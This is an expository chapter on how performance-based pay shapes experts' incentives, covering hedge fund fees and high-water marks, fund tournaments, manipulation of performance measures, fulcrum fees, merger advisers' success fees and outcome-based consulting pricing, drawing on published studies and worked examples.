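Giving an expert a share in the client's project leads the expert to recommend the best option, as the previous section explained. Hedge funds, which face few legal restrictions and invest for institutions and wealthy people, pay their managers in roughly this way. But hedge fund managers take a share of their clients' profits without paying a share of their losses.

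Most hedge funds charge two fees. The annual management fee is usually 1% or 2% of the money in the fund, whether or not the fund makes a profit. The incentive fee is usually about 20% of the profit. Some contracts set a hurdle, a minimum return that clients must receive before the manager earns an incentive fee. With a hurdle of 3%, a $100 million fund that gains $10 million might pay the manager 20% of $7 million. Most contracts also have a high-water mark, the highest value the client's investment has reached. If $100 grows to $120 and then falls to $105, the client pays no new incentive fee until the investment is worth more than $120.

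*High Water Marks* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross, 1998) gives the example of George Soros's Quantum Fund, which charged a 1% management fee and 20% of profits. In 1995 the fund gained 49% before fees on $3.7 billion, and its managers earned an estimated $393 million. In 1996 it lost 1.5%, and they earned only the $54 million management fee.

### Why a one-sided fee rewards risk

Suppose a manager runs a $100 million fund for a 20% incentive fee and no management fee. If he makes a safe gain of 5%, he earns $1 million. If he takes a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 30%, he earns $6 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $3 million. The bet makes no profit on average before the fee, so his clients lose an average of $3 million after it. If he also had to pay 20% of any loss, the bet would earn him nothing on average, and he would choose the safe gain.

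The manager's fee is 0.2 × max(0, profit), which has the same form as the payoff of a call option. A call option is a right to buy something at a fixed price, and its owner uses it only when the market price is higher. Like other contracts with limited liability, an option becomes more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain. If the fund's return follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the expected fee is

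0.2 × σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.08σ

as a share of the fund's value. With σ = 10%, a manager with no skill expects to earn about $0.8 million from the $100 million fund. With σ = 20%, he expects about $1.6 million.

Goetzmann and colleagues used option pricing to value the whole hedge fund contract. For typical funds, they put the present value of all future fees at 10% to 20% of the money a client invests, and in some cases as high as 33%. The incentive fee makes up a larger share of that value when returns are volatile and clients are likely to leave. The contract can still be worth signing, because a manager who beats the market by as little as three percentage points a year, after adjusting for risk, could earn back the fees.

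The high-water mark makes gambling less attractive to a manager who plans to stay in business. If he loses 30%, the fund has to gain 43% before he earns another incentive fee. But a manager who is already far below the mark may feel he has little left to lose. *Risking or Derisking* (Yin and Zhang, 2023) reviews economists' models, which give different predictions of what he will do. In a model by Panageas and Westerfield, a manager with no final date keeps a constant share of the fund in risky assets, while one with a fixed final date takes unlimited risk as that date approaches. In a model by Lan, Wang and Yang, a manager reduces risk after losses, because he would lose his future management fees if the fund closed.

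A manager who dislikes risk may also be more cautious with an option than he would be with his own money. Suppose the $100 million fund is now worth $120 million, and the manager is due a $4 million fee if nothing changes. A 1% fall in the fund would cost him $240,000, or 6% of his fee. The option magnifies the fund's risk sixfold for him, which gives him a reason to reduce it. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out the best strategy for a risk-averse manager paid with a call option on the assets he controls. The manager sometimes chooses less volatility than he would with his own money, and he reduces it further if he receives more options. As the fund's value approaches zero, however, the risk he takes grows without limit.

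Using data on hedge funds from 1994 to 2015, Yin and Zhang estimated that future management fees made up about 40% of the present value of managers' pay, future incentive fees about 30%, and managers' own investments in their funds the rest. Managers took less risk when management fees made up more of the total. Monthly volatility was about 0.24 percentage points lower at the 90th percentile of that share than at the 10th. These figures depend on a model of future fees, because nobody outside the funds can observe managers' pay directly. But they suggest that many managers care more about keeping the fund open than about increasing the option value of their incentive fees.

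### Whether managers who fall behind gamble

Mutual funds, which sell shares to the public, rarely charge an incentive fee. Most charge a percentage of the assets they manage. Their pay still resembles an option, because investors put a lot of money into the funds with the best recent returns but are slower to take money out of the worst ones. A manager who is behind in July might therefore take more risk to try to finish near the top, much as entrants in forecasting contests exaggerate to win a prize.

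Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility more in the later part of the year than funds that were winning. The difference grew over the period, as the industry expanded and investors followed performance more closely.

Their result depended on monthly returns, and half a year has only six, too few to measure volatility well. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. He traced the difference to a bias in the monthly estimates. If a fund's return on one day tends to resemble its return the day before, gains and losses build up over the month, and monthly returns vary more than one would expect from the daily ones. A change in this pattern can look like a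 manager's decision to take more risk.

Managers who are ahead may react too. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) analyses a contest in which only the fund with the highest return wins a prize and managers can change their risk halfway through. With two funds, the leader does best by taking no risk and the other by taking as much as possible. With three or more, the leader should play safe only if the lead is large enough.

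For example, suppose a leader has two rivals who are equally far behind, and each rival's return for the rest of the year has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the leader is one point ahead and takes no risk, the leader wins only if neither rival makes up that point, which happens 29% of the time. Taking as much risk as the rivals raises the leader's chance of winning to about 36%. With a lead of ten points, the leader wins 71% of the time by taking no risk and only about 63% of the time by taking as much risk as the rivals.

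Chen and colleagues tested this with daily data on mutual funds from 1999 to 2022. After June, funds in the leading fifth of their investment style reduced their annualised volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. The funds with the largest leads reduced it most, as the model predicts. But the trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.34 points, which the model does not predict. The researchers suggest that trailing managers may fear losing their jobs. On this evidence, Brown and colleagues were right that losers took more risk than winners in the second half of the year, but this was because winners became more cautious.

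This doesn't show that contests between funds are harmless. In the model, every manager takes as much risk as possible in the first half of the year, because being well ahead at mid-year is valuable. Comparing leaders with laggards after June can't detect risk that all of them had been taking since January.

### What hedge fund clients paid

A one-sided fee is expensive for clients even if managers never take extra risk to increase it. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied 5,917 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. Funds report returns after fees, so the researchers estimated profits and fees from those returns and each fund's contract terms. The contracts set incentive fees at an average of 19% of profits. Before fees, clients' investments earned $228.2 billion more than the riskless return, and clients paid $113.3 billion of this, or 49.6%,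 in incentive fees. After also paying management fees, they kept 36 cents of each dollar earned above the riskless return.

To show how a 20% fee can become much larger, Ben-David and colleagues start with a client who invests $1,000 in Fund A. The fund gains $100 in the first year, loses $50 in the second and gains $60 in the third. She pays $20 in the first year and nothing in the second. In the third year she pays only $2, because the high-water mark exempts the first $50 of the gain. Her total fee is $22 on a profit of $110, exactly 20%.

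If she leaves after the second year, though, she has paid $20 on a profit of $50, or 40%. She also loses the right to earn back the $50 without paying a fee. The same happens if the manager closes the fund. If she stays in Fund A but has also lost $50 in Fund B, her combined profit is $60. She still pays $22, or 37%, because she can't use a loss in one fund to reduce the fee in another.

All these effects appear in the data. The table starts with the fees on profits that clients did not later lose and adds each effect in turn:

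| Effect included | Incentive fees as a share of profits |
|---|---|
| Fees on profits that clients did not later lose | 19.1% |
| Losses elsewhere that did not reduce those fees | 34.5% |
| Fees on gains later lost, where the client withdrew | 42.9% |
| Fees on gains later lost, where the fund closed | 48.3% |
| Fees on gains later lost, where the client was still invested in 2016 | 49.6% |

In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, yet clients paid $4.4 billion in incentive fees to the managers whose funds made money. Clients tended to withdraw after losses, when the high-water mark would have saved them the most in future fees, and managers were also more likely to close funds after losses. Clients who moved their money after losses did not earn better returns.

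The fees were also poorly matched to funds' long-run performance. Ben-David and colleagues found that funds that lost money over their lifetimes still collected incentive fees of about 0.8% of their assets a year. Funds earning about 4% a year charged around half of their profits on average, while those earning more than 8% charged about a quarter.

The form of the contract can produce a high effective rate without any misconduct. Suppose a fund's return above the riskless rate has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 10%. In the first year, a 20% fee on gains alone would average about 1.1% of the fund, or 38% of the expected profit. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies or large stakes in them, also usually take 20% of profits, but Ben-David and colleagues estimate that their effective rate over the same years was only 21.8%. This is probably because private equity investors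 usually commit their money for years, so fewer of them leave after a loss, and they settle the manager's share over the life of the fund.

Ben-David and colleagues doubt that clients knew about all this and thought the managers worth the price. They note that people in the industry estimate total incentive fees by applying the contractual rate to average returns, which understates the fees by half or more. No survey from the 1990s records what clients expected. By 2019, some investors were asking for "1-and-30" contracts, with a lower management fee and a 30% incentive fee, to bring managers' interests closer to their own. The researchers warn that the effective rate could easily be double the 30% in the contract.

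### Manipulating the performance figures

Clients choose funds partly by their records, so managers also have a reason to improve their reported returns without improving the investments. One method is to push up share prices at the end of the year. Suppose a fund owns a million shares of a small company that last traded at $20. Late on the last trading day, the manager buys another 20,000 shares, which pushes the closing price to $21. He overpays by at most $20,000, but the original holding is worth $1 million more on paper, and a 20% fee on that gain is $200,000.

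If the price falls back in January, the high-water mark protects clients who stay, because they pay no new fee until the fund recovers the $1 million. Clients who leave don't get the fee back, and the manager keeps his place in the annual rankings. Using an average of several days' prices would make manipulation more expensive, as averaging several readings would for bets on a single thermometer reading.

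Another method is to smooth reported returns. This is easiest with assets that rarely trade, such as unlisted loans, because the manager has to estimate what they are worth. Smoothing raises the Sharpe ratio, a common performance measure that divides a fund's average return above the riskless rate by the standard deviation of its returns. Suppose the true monthly returns are independent, and each month the manager reports the average of this month's return and last month's. The average return stays the same, but the standard deviation falls by 29%, so the Sharpe ratio rises by 41%. A client can look for smoothing by checking whether each month's return resembles the one before. But honest managers can produce the same pattern if the only prices available are out of date.

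Options allow a manager to raise the Sharpe ratio without misstating any price. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, first point out that the ratio treats unusually high returns as risk. They imagine an analyst who knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the coming year. Using American share prices from 1981 to 1999, they calculate that buying the better half and betting against the worse half would have gained an average of about 64% a year in a typical industry, with no losing years. Yet the gains varied so much that even a fund spread across all the industries would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, while ordinary strategies often have ratios between 1 and 3.

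A manager can therefore raise the fund's Sharpe ratio by selling its highest returns. Suppose a fund has four equally likely returns above the riskless rate: −10%, 0%, 10% and 40%. Its average is 10% and its Sharpe ratio is 0.53. The manager sells a call option that gives the buyer any return above 10%, and receives 5 percentage points for it. The fund's returns are now −5%, 5%, 15% and 15%. The option pays the buyer 7.5 points on average, 2.5 more than the manager received, so the fund's average return falls to 7.5%, but its Sharpe ratio rises to 0.90.

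Goetzmann and colleagues show that the best way to raise the ratio with options is to sell both insurance against large falls and the right to large gains. Such a fund earns a regular income and occasionally suffers a huge loss. Suppose a manager earns 1% a month above the riskless rate, except in the 2% of months when a crash costs the fund 49%. On average he earns nothing for his clients. But he has a 48% chance of getting through three years without a crash, in which case his record shows steady gains and no volatility.

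Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund firm in Dallas, boasted in 1998 of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". Goetzmann and colleagues write that it appears to have achieved this partly by selling insurance of this kind on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its clients, lost nearly $43 million. Funds that bet on announced mergers going through also usually make a small profit and lose heavily when deals collapse, so a high ratio with occasional crashes doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

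In a later paper, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming could substantially change popular measures of performance even when trading was expensive. They proposed a measure that resembles the average satisfaction of a risk-averse client over the fund's history. In simplified form, for monthly returns r relative to the riskless rate,

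score = ln(average of (1 + r)^(1 − A)) / (1 − A),

where A is greater than 1 and sets how much the client dislikes risk. The score is roughly the steady monthly return that such a client would find equally good. With A = 3, a month with a gain of 1% contributes 0.98 to the average and a month with a loss of 49% contributes 3.84. If the crash insurer has one crash in three years, his average return is −0.4% a month but his score is −2.9%.

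Under the conditions in the paper, a manager with no special information can't expect to raise this score by trading, but he can still get lucky. If no crash happens in the three years, the insurer scores about +1% a month, the same as a manager who can earn 1% without risk. A client who hires the managers with the best scores will therefore hire some crash insurers, unless she waits long enough for the crashes to happen.

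### The symmetric fee

The most direct remedy for a one-sided fee is to cut the manager's pay for poor results by as much as it rises for good ones. US law has required this of mutual funds with incentive fees since 1970, though the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, notes an exception for funds whose shareholders are all "qualified clients" as regulators define them. The required fee is called a fulcrum fee because it rises and falls around a central point, the return on a benchmark such as the S&P 500 share index.

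Elton, Gruber and Blake (2002), in *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds*, found that only 108 of 6,716 stock and bond funds charged an incentive fee in 1999, though these held 10.5% of the assets. All of them capped how much the fee could rise or fall with performance, which makes it less symmetric than it looks. Suppose a fund charges 1% of assets, plus or minus a tenth of the difference between its return and the benchmark, up to a difference of 4 points. The fee then ranges from 0.6% to 1.4%. A manager who is 4 points behind loses nothing more by falling further but earns more by catching up, so his fee is like an option. A manager 4 points ahead has the opposite incentive, since he can't earn more but could earn less.

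Managers seem to have responded to this. Elton and colleagues looked at how risk changed after the second year in stock funds that measured performance over three years. The variance of returns around the benchmark generally rose. It rose almost one and a half times as much in the fifth of funds furthest behind as in the average fund, and less than a seventh as much in the fifth furthest ahead. These differences were only weakly significant, but the pattern did not appear in similar funds without incentive fees.

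The funds with fulcrum fees earned their investors about 0.08% a month more than comparable funds, after adjusting for risk. Slightly more than half of this difference came from choosing better investments and the rest from lower expenses. The comparison can't show whether the fee made managers work harder or attracted better ones. The managers didn't earn much from the fee, since the average incentive adjustment was almost exactly zero.

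Managers can also game the fee through the benchmark. Many stock funds held far more shares in small companies than their benchmark did, which can raise the expected return without any skill in choosing shares. Firms that managed their own funds could set easier benchmarks. A quarter of those funds used the average return of other mutual funds, which is easier to beat than a share index because it is measured after expenses. None of the funds with outside managers used this benchmark.

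A firm can also abandon the fee when it becomes costly. The 18 funds that dropped their incentive fees during the 1990s had all been earning negative ones. Nine soon merged or closed. The other nine kept the same managers, and the funds' expenses rose by an average of 0.16% of assets. *Carrot and Stick*, a study of incentive fees at mutual funds, quotes a 2017 call by Abigail Johnson of the fund group Fidelity for fulcrum fees to "be used more widely".

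### Own money, clawbacks and imitators

Clients can also ask a manager to invest his own money in the fund, so that he shares the losses. His share has to be large to change his choice in the earlier example. Suppose he pays no fee on his own part of the $100 million fund and cares only about his average earnings. He will prefer the safe 5% gain to an even chance of gaining or losing 30% only if he owns at least $28.6 million of the fund. A smaller share is enough if he dislikes risk, and most people would dislike making that bet with their savings.

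A clawback requires a manager to return past pay if later losses wipe out the gains. Hedge funds seldom try to recover money already paid to employees. According to The Hedge Fund Law Report, recovering a paid bonus is expensive and legally difficult, so fund managers who speak of a clawback usually mean withholding a bonus they have not yet paid.

Even an enforceable clawback doesn't solve the problem. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) shows that a manager with no skill can imitate one who has it. Suppose a skilled manager reliably earns 12% a year above the riskless rate. An imitator can bet the whole fund each year at fair odds, gaining 12% with probability 1/1.12, or about 89%, and losing everything otherwise. After five years, 57% of imitators have the same record and fees as the skilled manager. A clawback covering those five years would recover fees from the other 43%,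 but not from the successful imitators.

Foster and Young prove that if a fee carries no penalty for bad performance, imitators can earn at least as much from it, per dollar of expected return, as the most skilled managers. They also conclude that neither penalties nor requiring managers to own part of the fund fully solves the problem, because of what managers can do with options and similar contracts. Their later paper, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), reports that imitators can still capture a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled managers when clients postpone payment, add clawbacks or impose outright penalties. By contrast, it notes that some performance measures can't be manipulated. But even if a fee is based on such a measure, an imitator who can't raise his expected score can still gain if the contract pays for high scores and charges little for low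 ones.

A large deposit that the manager forfeits if the fund fails would deter imitators, but it might deter skilled managers too. In *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, Chassang (2011) explains that Foster and Young assume a skilled manager can invest his own savings as profitably as his clients' money. Early income is then worth much more to him than later income, so he won't put up a deposit large enough to keep imitators out.

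### Changing how much the manager controls

Chassang's proposal starts from the symmetric linear contract, in which the manager receives a fixed share of any gain over a default investment and pays the same share of any shortfall. If the manager's research costs no more than 4% of the extra return it produces, a 20% share guarantees the client at least two-thirds of the surplus a perfect arrangement would create. No other contract can guarantee more under that condition alone. But managers can't pay their share of large losses, so Chassang looks for a contract that gives almost the same results without ever charging them.

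With a high-water mark, a 20% fee can end up close to 20% of a fund's final profit or well above it, depending on the order of gains and losses. Suppose a fund gains $1 million in each of 20 periods and loses $1 million in each of 10, for a total profit of $10 million. If it repeats a cycle of two gains and then a loss ten times, the fee is $2.2 million, or 22% of the final profit. If all the gains come first, the fee is $4 million, or 40% of the final profit.

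Under Chassang's contract, the client also changes how much of her money the manager controls. She keeps the rest in the default investment, but the manager still says how he would invest all of it. The share he controls in the next period is

(0.2 × missed gains) / (overpayment + 0.2 × missed gains).

The overpayment is the amount by which his total fees exceed 20% of the profits he has made for her. The missed gains are the most extra gain she could have made by letting him control all the money from any past date until now. If both are zero, he controls all the money. He receives his 20% of a new gain only when he isn't overpaid.

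For instance, suppose a manager has received exactly 20% of the profits so far, and then loses $1 million. He is now overpaid by $200,000 and the client has missed no gains, so the share of her money he manages falls to zero. If his suggestions would have earned $1 million in the next period, her missed gains are $1 million and he manages half of her money again. Another period like that raises his share to three-quarters. If his suggestions keep losing money instead, she loses nothing because he is managing none of her money. When all the gains come first, the client therefore avoids most of the later losses.

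Chassang proves that over many periods the client does nearly as well as under the linear contract, whatever pattern the returns follow. The shortfall per period shrinks with the square root of the number of periods, so halving it takes four times as many periods. Unskilled managers can still earn something by luck. To discourage them, Chassang adds an entry fee and pays managers only once their gains exceed a threshold that rises with the size of the bets they have made. In the model, even a small fee is enough. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because Chassang assumes that managers are patient and can't profitably invest their own savings. Chassang leaves open whether real managers would understand the contract well enough to respond as the theory predicts, and proposes experiments with real market returns to find out.

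Foster and Young allow that investors could also tell skilled managers from imitators if they knew exactly what strategies the managers used. Such process evidence works only if someone competent examines it. The head of Integral told museum officials, by his account and theirs, that the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and could lose money only if the shares behind its options fell by more than 30%. An options trader would have recognised this as a description of selling insurance against a crash.

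## Consultants and merger advisers paid on success

A company that wants to buy another usually hires an investment bank to value the target, plan the bid and negotiate. Much of the bank's fee is often a success fee, due only if the deal closes. The bank can collect this fee even if the acquisition loses the buyer money, whereas a hedge fund manager's share of profits requires a profit.

Suppose a company is ready to pay $1 billion for a target. Its bank will receive $2 million whatever happens and another $8 million if the deal closes. The bank discovers that the target is worth only $950 million to the buyer. If the bank reports this, the buyer drops the deal and the bank loses the $8 million. If the bank keeps quiet, it collects the $8 million, and the buyer's shareholders lose $50 million plus the fees.

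The fee can also distort advice about a good deal. Suppose the target is worth $1.08 billion to the buyer and the bank's success fee is 0.8% of the price. A bid of $1 billion has a 60% chance of succeeding, and a bid of $1.05 billion has a 90% chance. The higher bid raises the bank's expected fee from $4.8 million to about $7.6 million but cuts the buyer's expected gain, before fees, from $48 million to $27 million.

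Paying the adviser a share of the buyer's gain would remove this conflict, as holding shares in the client's project does for an expert. But this requires measuring the gain, and a merged company's accounts don't show what the buyer would have earned without the merger.

### What happened to the buyers

Most of the early evidence comes from tender offers, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares directly from the target's shareholders. Robyn McLaughlin's 1990 study examined the contracts in 195 of them. More than 80% of the typical fee was due only if the acquisition went through, according to McConnell and Sibilkov (2016), in *Do Investment Banks Have Incentives to Help Clients Make Value-Creating Acquisitions?* Only 6% of the bidders paid a fixed fee. McLaughlin rejected one possible defence of these contracts, that buyers use banks to get deals done and don't rely on their valuations.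 The evidence for rejecting it was anecdotal, such as Robert Campeau's statement that his bankers' advice was part of the reason he raised his bid for Federated Department Stores by $500 million.

Rau (2000), in *Investment bank market share, contingent fee payments, and the performance of acquiring firms*, tested whether buyers did worse when more of their investment bank's fee was contingent. Among deals completed between 1980 and 1991, an average of 39% of the fee was contingent in 372 mergers and 66% in 388 tender offers. For 129 of the tender offers, Rau compared the contingent proportion with the buyer's share return, relative to the market, over the following year. The estimated coefficient was about −22. If the proportion runs from 0 to 1, the only reading that gives plausible returns, a buyer whose bank's fee was 80% contingent did about 4.5 percentage points worse than one with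 a 60% contingent fee.

The relation was strong at 12 months, weaker at 6 and 18, and not statistically significant at 24. The contingent fee and the other factors in the comparison together explained only about 6% of the variation in returns. Rau found no relation in mergers, where the sample was between 69 and 79 cases.

Rau found little sign that reputation restrained banks between 1980 and 1994 where their contracts did not. Banks that had completed a larger share of their past deals went on to win more business, while the past performance of their clients made no difference. The five leading banks completed 74% of the tender offers in which the buyer's share price fell on the announcement and 65% of those in which it rose. However, the leading banks' clients saw their shares rise by about 3.6% on average when a tender offer was announced, compared with 0.3% or less for clients of other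 banks, so investors did not expect these deals to be bad.

Buyers may use contingent fees more often in hard deals, in which case the fees would not be the cause of the poor returns. A buyer who expects a fight has more reason to offer a large success fee and is also more likely to overpay. Rau's estimate hardly changed after adjusting for hostile bids, rival bidders, payment in shares and the bank's rank. But no database records how badly a chief executive wanted the target, so Rau could not adjust for it. A chief executive determined to win might promise the bank a large success fee and then overpay, even if the bank gave honest advice.

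Some studies reach a more favourable conclusion. Hunter and Walker (1990), in *An Empirical Examination of Investment Banking Merger Fee Contracts*, found that higher fees went with larger gains in 126 American mergers, and concluded that the standard contracts gave bankers suitable incentives. Hunter and Jagtiani (2003), in *An analysis of advisor choice, fees, and effort in mergers and acquisitions*, found that, in 5,337 deals, contingent fees helped speed up completion and larger fees went with larger gains for the buyer. These results are compatible with Rau's, because the size of a fee and the share that depends on closing are separate terms of the contract. A bank may work harder for a larger fee and still be reluctant to recommend abandoning a deal.

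A much larger study, *Done Deal! Advisor impact on Pricing, Premia, Returns, and Deal Completion* (Ecer and Trautmann, 2020), compared deals with and without an adviser across 35,979 transactions from 1978 to 2020. It found that buyers with financial advisers completed more deals but paid higher prices, and that their shares did worse when the deals were announced. Because difficult deals may attract advisers, the study compared similar deals and also used the collapse of Lehman Brothers, which left some companies without their usual bank. Both methods indicated that buyers' advisers raised prices. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the fee's form, since nearly all such advisers have a large success fee.

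Ecer and Trautmann suggest that the executives who hire the bank may, like the bank, want the deal to be completed. They cite Grinstein and Hribar, who found that about 39% of acquiring firms gave their chief executive a bonus for completing a deal, and that the bonuses did not appear to depend on how well the deal performed. If so, the success fee encourages the bank to do what the executives want, at the shareholders' expense.

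A bank that advises the seller has an incentive closer to its client's, because a higher price raises its fee. The incentive is weak, though. With a fee of 1% of the price, holding out for another $10 million earns the bank $100,000, while losing a $1 billion sale costs it $10 million. McLaughlin (1996), in *Adverse Contract Incentives and Investment Banker Reputation*, simulated such contracts and estimated that they could cost target companies up to 16.7% of their value, before allowing for the bank's concern for its reputation. But Calomiris and Hitscherich (2007) found that sellers did not get higher prices when a larger share of the bank's fee was fixed. They also found that fees tended to be larger when a larger share was contingent, as one would expect if banks require compensation for risk.

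### Charging for the client's decision

A success fee depends on what the client decides to do, since a client who is buying a company can always call off the deal. Esö and Szentes (2007), in *The Price of Advice*, show that such a fee can be the most profitable for a consultant who doesn't know what her information is worth to the client. In Kellogg Insight's *The Price of Advice* (2008), Esö compares the consultant to someone who holds the key to an encrypted file but doesn't know what the file contains or how the client will use it.

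In the model, a client is considering a project with a known cost and has a private estimate of its value. The consultant's information will make that estimate more accurate, but only the client can tell whether the news is good or bad. Both can see whether he goes ahead. The consultant offers a menu in which each contract has an upfront fee and a second payment that depends on his decision. The second payment intended for a client with estimate v is

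p(v) = (b − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the share of clients with estimates below v, f(v) is the density of clients at v, and b is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the project's cost compares with clients' estimates.

For example, suppose the project costs 100 and clients' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so none of them would go ahead without advice. The consultant's information costs her nothing to provide and can move an estimate up or down by as much as 100, with every change in that range equally likely. Then b is 1 and the second payment is 100 − v. A client with an estimate of 80 chooses to pay 4.5 upfront and 20 more if he goes ahead. A client with an estimate of 90 expects to go ahead more often, so he prefers to pay 8 upfront and 10 more if he does. Clients with estimates below 50 don't hire her.

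The menu earns her about 4.2 per potential client. The best flat fee is 11.1, but only a third of clients would pay it, so it would earn her an average of 3.7. Esö and Szentes prove that she earns as much from the menu as she would if she could read the information herself. But the second payment prevents some worthwhile projects. The client who started at 80 goes ahead only if the project turns out to be worth at least 120, although it would be profitable at anything over 100.

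When clients are so optimistic that they would all go ahead without advice, b is 0 and the second payment is negative, so they pay more if they drop the project. In both cases the consultant earns more when she changes the client's mind. By this logic, a success fee suits a company that would not buy without advice, but a chief executive who has already decided to buy should pay his adviser more for talking him out of it.

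The contract maximises the consultant's profit, not the client's. A client who could set the terms would pay her a flat fee equal to the cost of providing the information. Esö and Szentes also assume that she can't distort what she reveals, which they say "is not a practical possibility for real-world consultants". A merger adviser who prepares the valuation has plenty of opportunity to distort it, and a fee that depends on the client's decision gives her a reason to.

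### How much consulting is priced on outcomes

Management consultants have traditionally charged for a project's scope and length, with part of the fee tied to hours. McKinsey now says that about a quarter of its global fees come from outcome-based pricing. The figure comes from a London media event, which Financial News' *AI will overhaul consulting fees, McKinsey says* dates to 4 November 2025. Michael Birshan, who runs the firm in the UK, Ireland and Israel, spoke to reporters there. According to Business Insider's *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money*, he said that clients now arrive with an outcome they want and that the fee depends mostly on McKinsey's performance, though some components remain fixed.

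Estimates of outcome pricing can differ greatly because firms and surveys count it differently. Suppose a client agrees to pay $6 million for a project and up to $4 million more if costs fall. One firm might count the whole $10 million as outcome-based, and another only the $4 million. A survey of "pure" outcome pricing, in which the entire fee depends on the result, would count none of it. A survey of all professional services would also include a lot of routine accounting and legal work, which is harder to price by outcome than McKinsey's projects. So outcome-based work could bring in a quarter of one firm's fees even if pure outcome pricing accounts for a very small share of fees across the industry.

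The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey's business model and talent overhaul* reports, citing one unnamed person, that performance-based bonuses make up roughly a third of what McKinsey charges. Outcome pricing may have grown since November 2025, or the source may have counted something else. McKinsey is a private firm, so outsiders can't check either figure against published accounts.

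Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, use principal-agent theory to explain when outcome pricing makes sense. They disclose that they discussed the subject with three senior executives at Accenture, a consulting firm whose practices they also analyse, and that Accenture has given money to Brynjolfsson's Stanford laboratory. They say the money was not for this study, which Accenture had no right to review.

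Their model applies the informativeness principle to two measures, the outcome and the consultant's inputs, such as hours. When consultants use AI privately, hours become a worse measure, because a report that once took a team several weeks may now take one person an afternoon. When a firm installs an AI system in the client's business, the system records its own results continuously, which makes outcomes easier to measure.

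But better measurement doesn't show who caused the outcome. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos split the noise in the outcome into measurement error and attribution risk, which is the effect of everything besides the consultant's work. In the linear contract from the opening section, suppose the consultant's risk aversion and cost of effort are both 1, the variance of the measurement error is 5, and the variance of attribution risk is 4. If the outcome is the only measure, the best share for the consultant is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Perfect measurement would raise it only to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect contracts that combine fixed and variable fees to last rather than give way to pure outcome pricing. The public examples they compare with the model fit it reasonably well, but they present this as a sign that the model is plausible and call for proper tests.

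They list merger advice among the services that suit outcome pricing, because a transaction's value is easy to measure and to attribute to the adviser. But for a buyer, that value is the price it pays, so a result can be easy to measure and attribute without being what the client wants.

In a newer example, the software company Salesforce charges for one of its AI customer-service agents only when the agent resolves a customer's problem without human help. It charges nothing if the customer asks for a person. The client can easily count resolutions, but a supplier with this contract would also earn more by making the button for reaching a person harder to find.

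### What the contract has to settle

A furniture company that spends about $50 million a year on deliveries might offer consultants 20% of whatever they save in the first year. The two sides need a baseline to measure the saving. If a strike raised last year's cost to $53 million and that figure is the baseline, the consultants will earn $600,000 when costs return to normal, even if their advice is useless. The consultants therefore have a reason to propose the most expensive recent year, while the company has a reason to propose a budget that already includes cuts it was planning.

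Consultants can also choose clients whose results will improve anyway. Suppose one client's costs would fall by $8 million without help and by $9 million with it, while another's would stay the same without help and fall by $5 million with it. At 20% of the measured saving, the consultants earn $1.8 million from the first client and $1 million from the second, although their help saves the second client five times as much. Likewise, a company that expects its costs to rise will find a fee based on savings especially attractive, since it may pay nothing for the advice.

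Even with a fair baseline, disputes arise about who produced a saving. If the furniture company's own purchasing team renegotiates its fuel contract during the project, both the team and the consultants will claim the saving. The company could apply the plan at half of its depots and compare them with the rest, choosing the depots at random so that the consultants can't pick ones that were already improving. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos recommend randomised trials of this kind but note that many projects can't be tested this way. A company can't reorganise a random half of its head office, for example.

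The fee also needs adjusting for events outside anyone's control. If orders fall by a tenth and delivery costs fall with them, the company could owe the consultants $1 million just because it had a bad year. It would be fairer to base the fee on the saving per delivery, adjusted for the price of fuel. The consultants will be more eager to adjust for events that raise costs than for events that lower them. If they get exclusions for strikes and storms but not for cheap fuel, their fee becomes one-sided, like a hedge fund manager's.

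The contract must also say who may change the plan. The company might adopt only the easy half, or delay the rest until the measurement period ends, and either would let it use the advice without paying for all of it. The consultants may therefore ask to control how the company carries out the plan, or to be paid as if it had followed the plan in full. Either term can make it expensive for managers to correct a mistake. A manager who discovers that a new delivery route is dangerous should be able to drop it without negotiating over a fee.

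The date of measurement matters most when savings come before the costs they cause. Suppose the consultants recommend less maintenance on the company's lorries, which saves $2 million in the first year but leads to $6 million of extra repairs in the third. The consultants earn $400,000, and the company loses $4 million on top of the fee. Measuring over three years would expose the problem, but the consultants would wait longer for their money, and more unrelated events would affect the result. The company could instead hold back part of the fee until the third year, or have an engineer review the maintenance plan before adopting it. The engineer's review is a form of process evidence that can reveal the problem before any lorry breaks down.

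### Professions that ban contingent fees

Some professions ban contingent fees for certain work instead of trying to write a better results contract. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbids its members to charge audit clients contingent fees. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, has a similar rule. Suppose a company promised its auditor an extra $1 million for passing its accounts without objection. The company and the auditor might both be happy with this contract, but lenders and investors rely on the audit and had no say in the auditor's pay. By contrast, a merger adviser's main duty is to the client, who at least agreed to the success fee.

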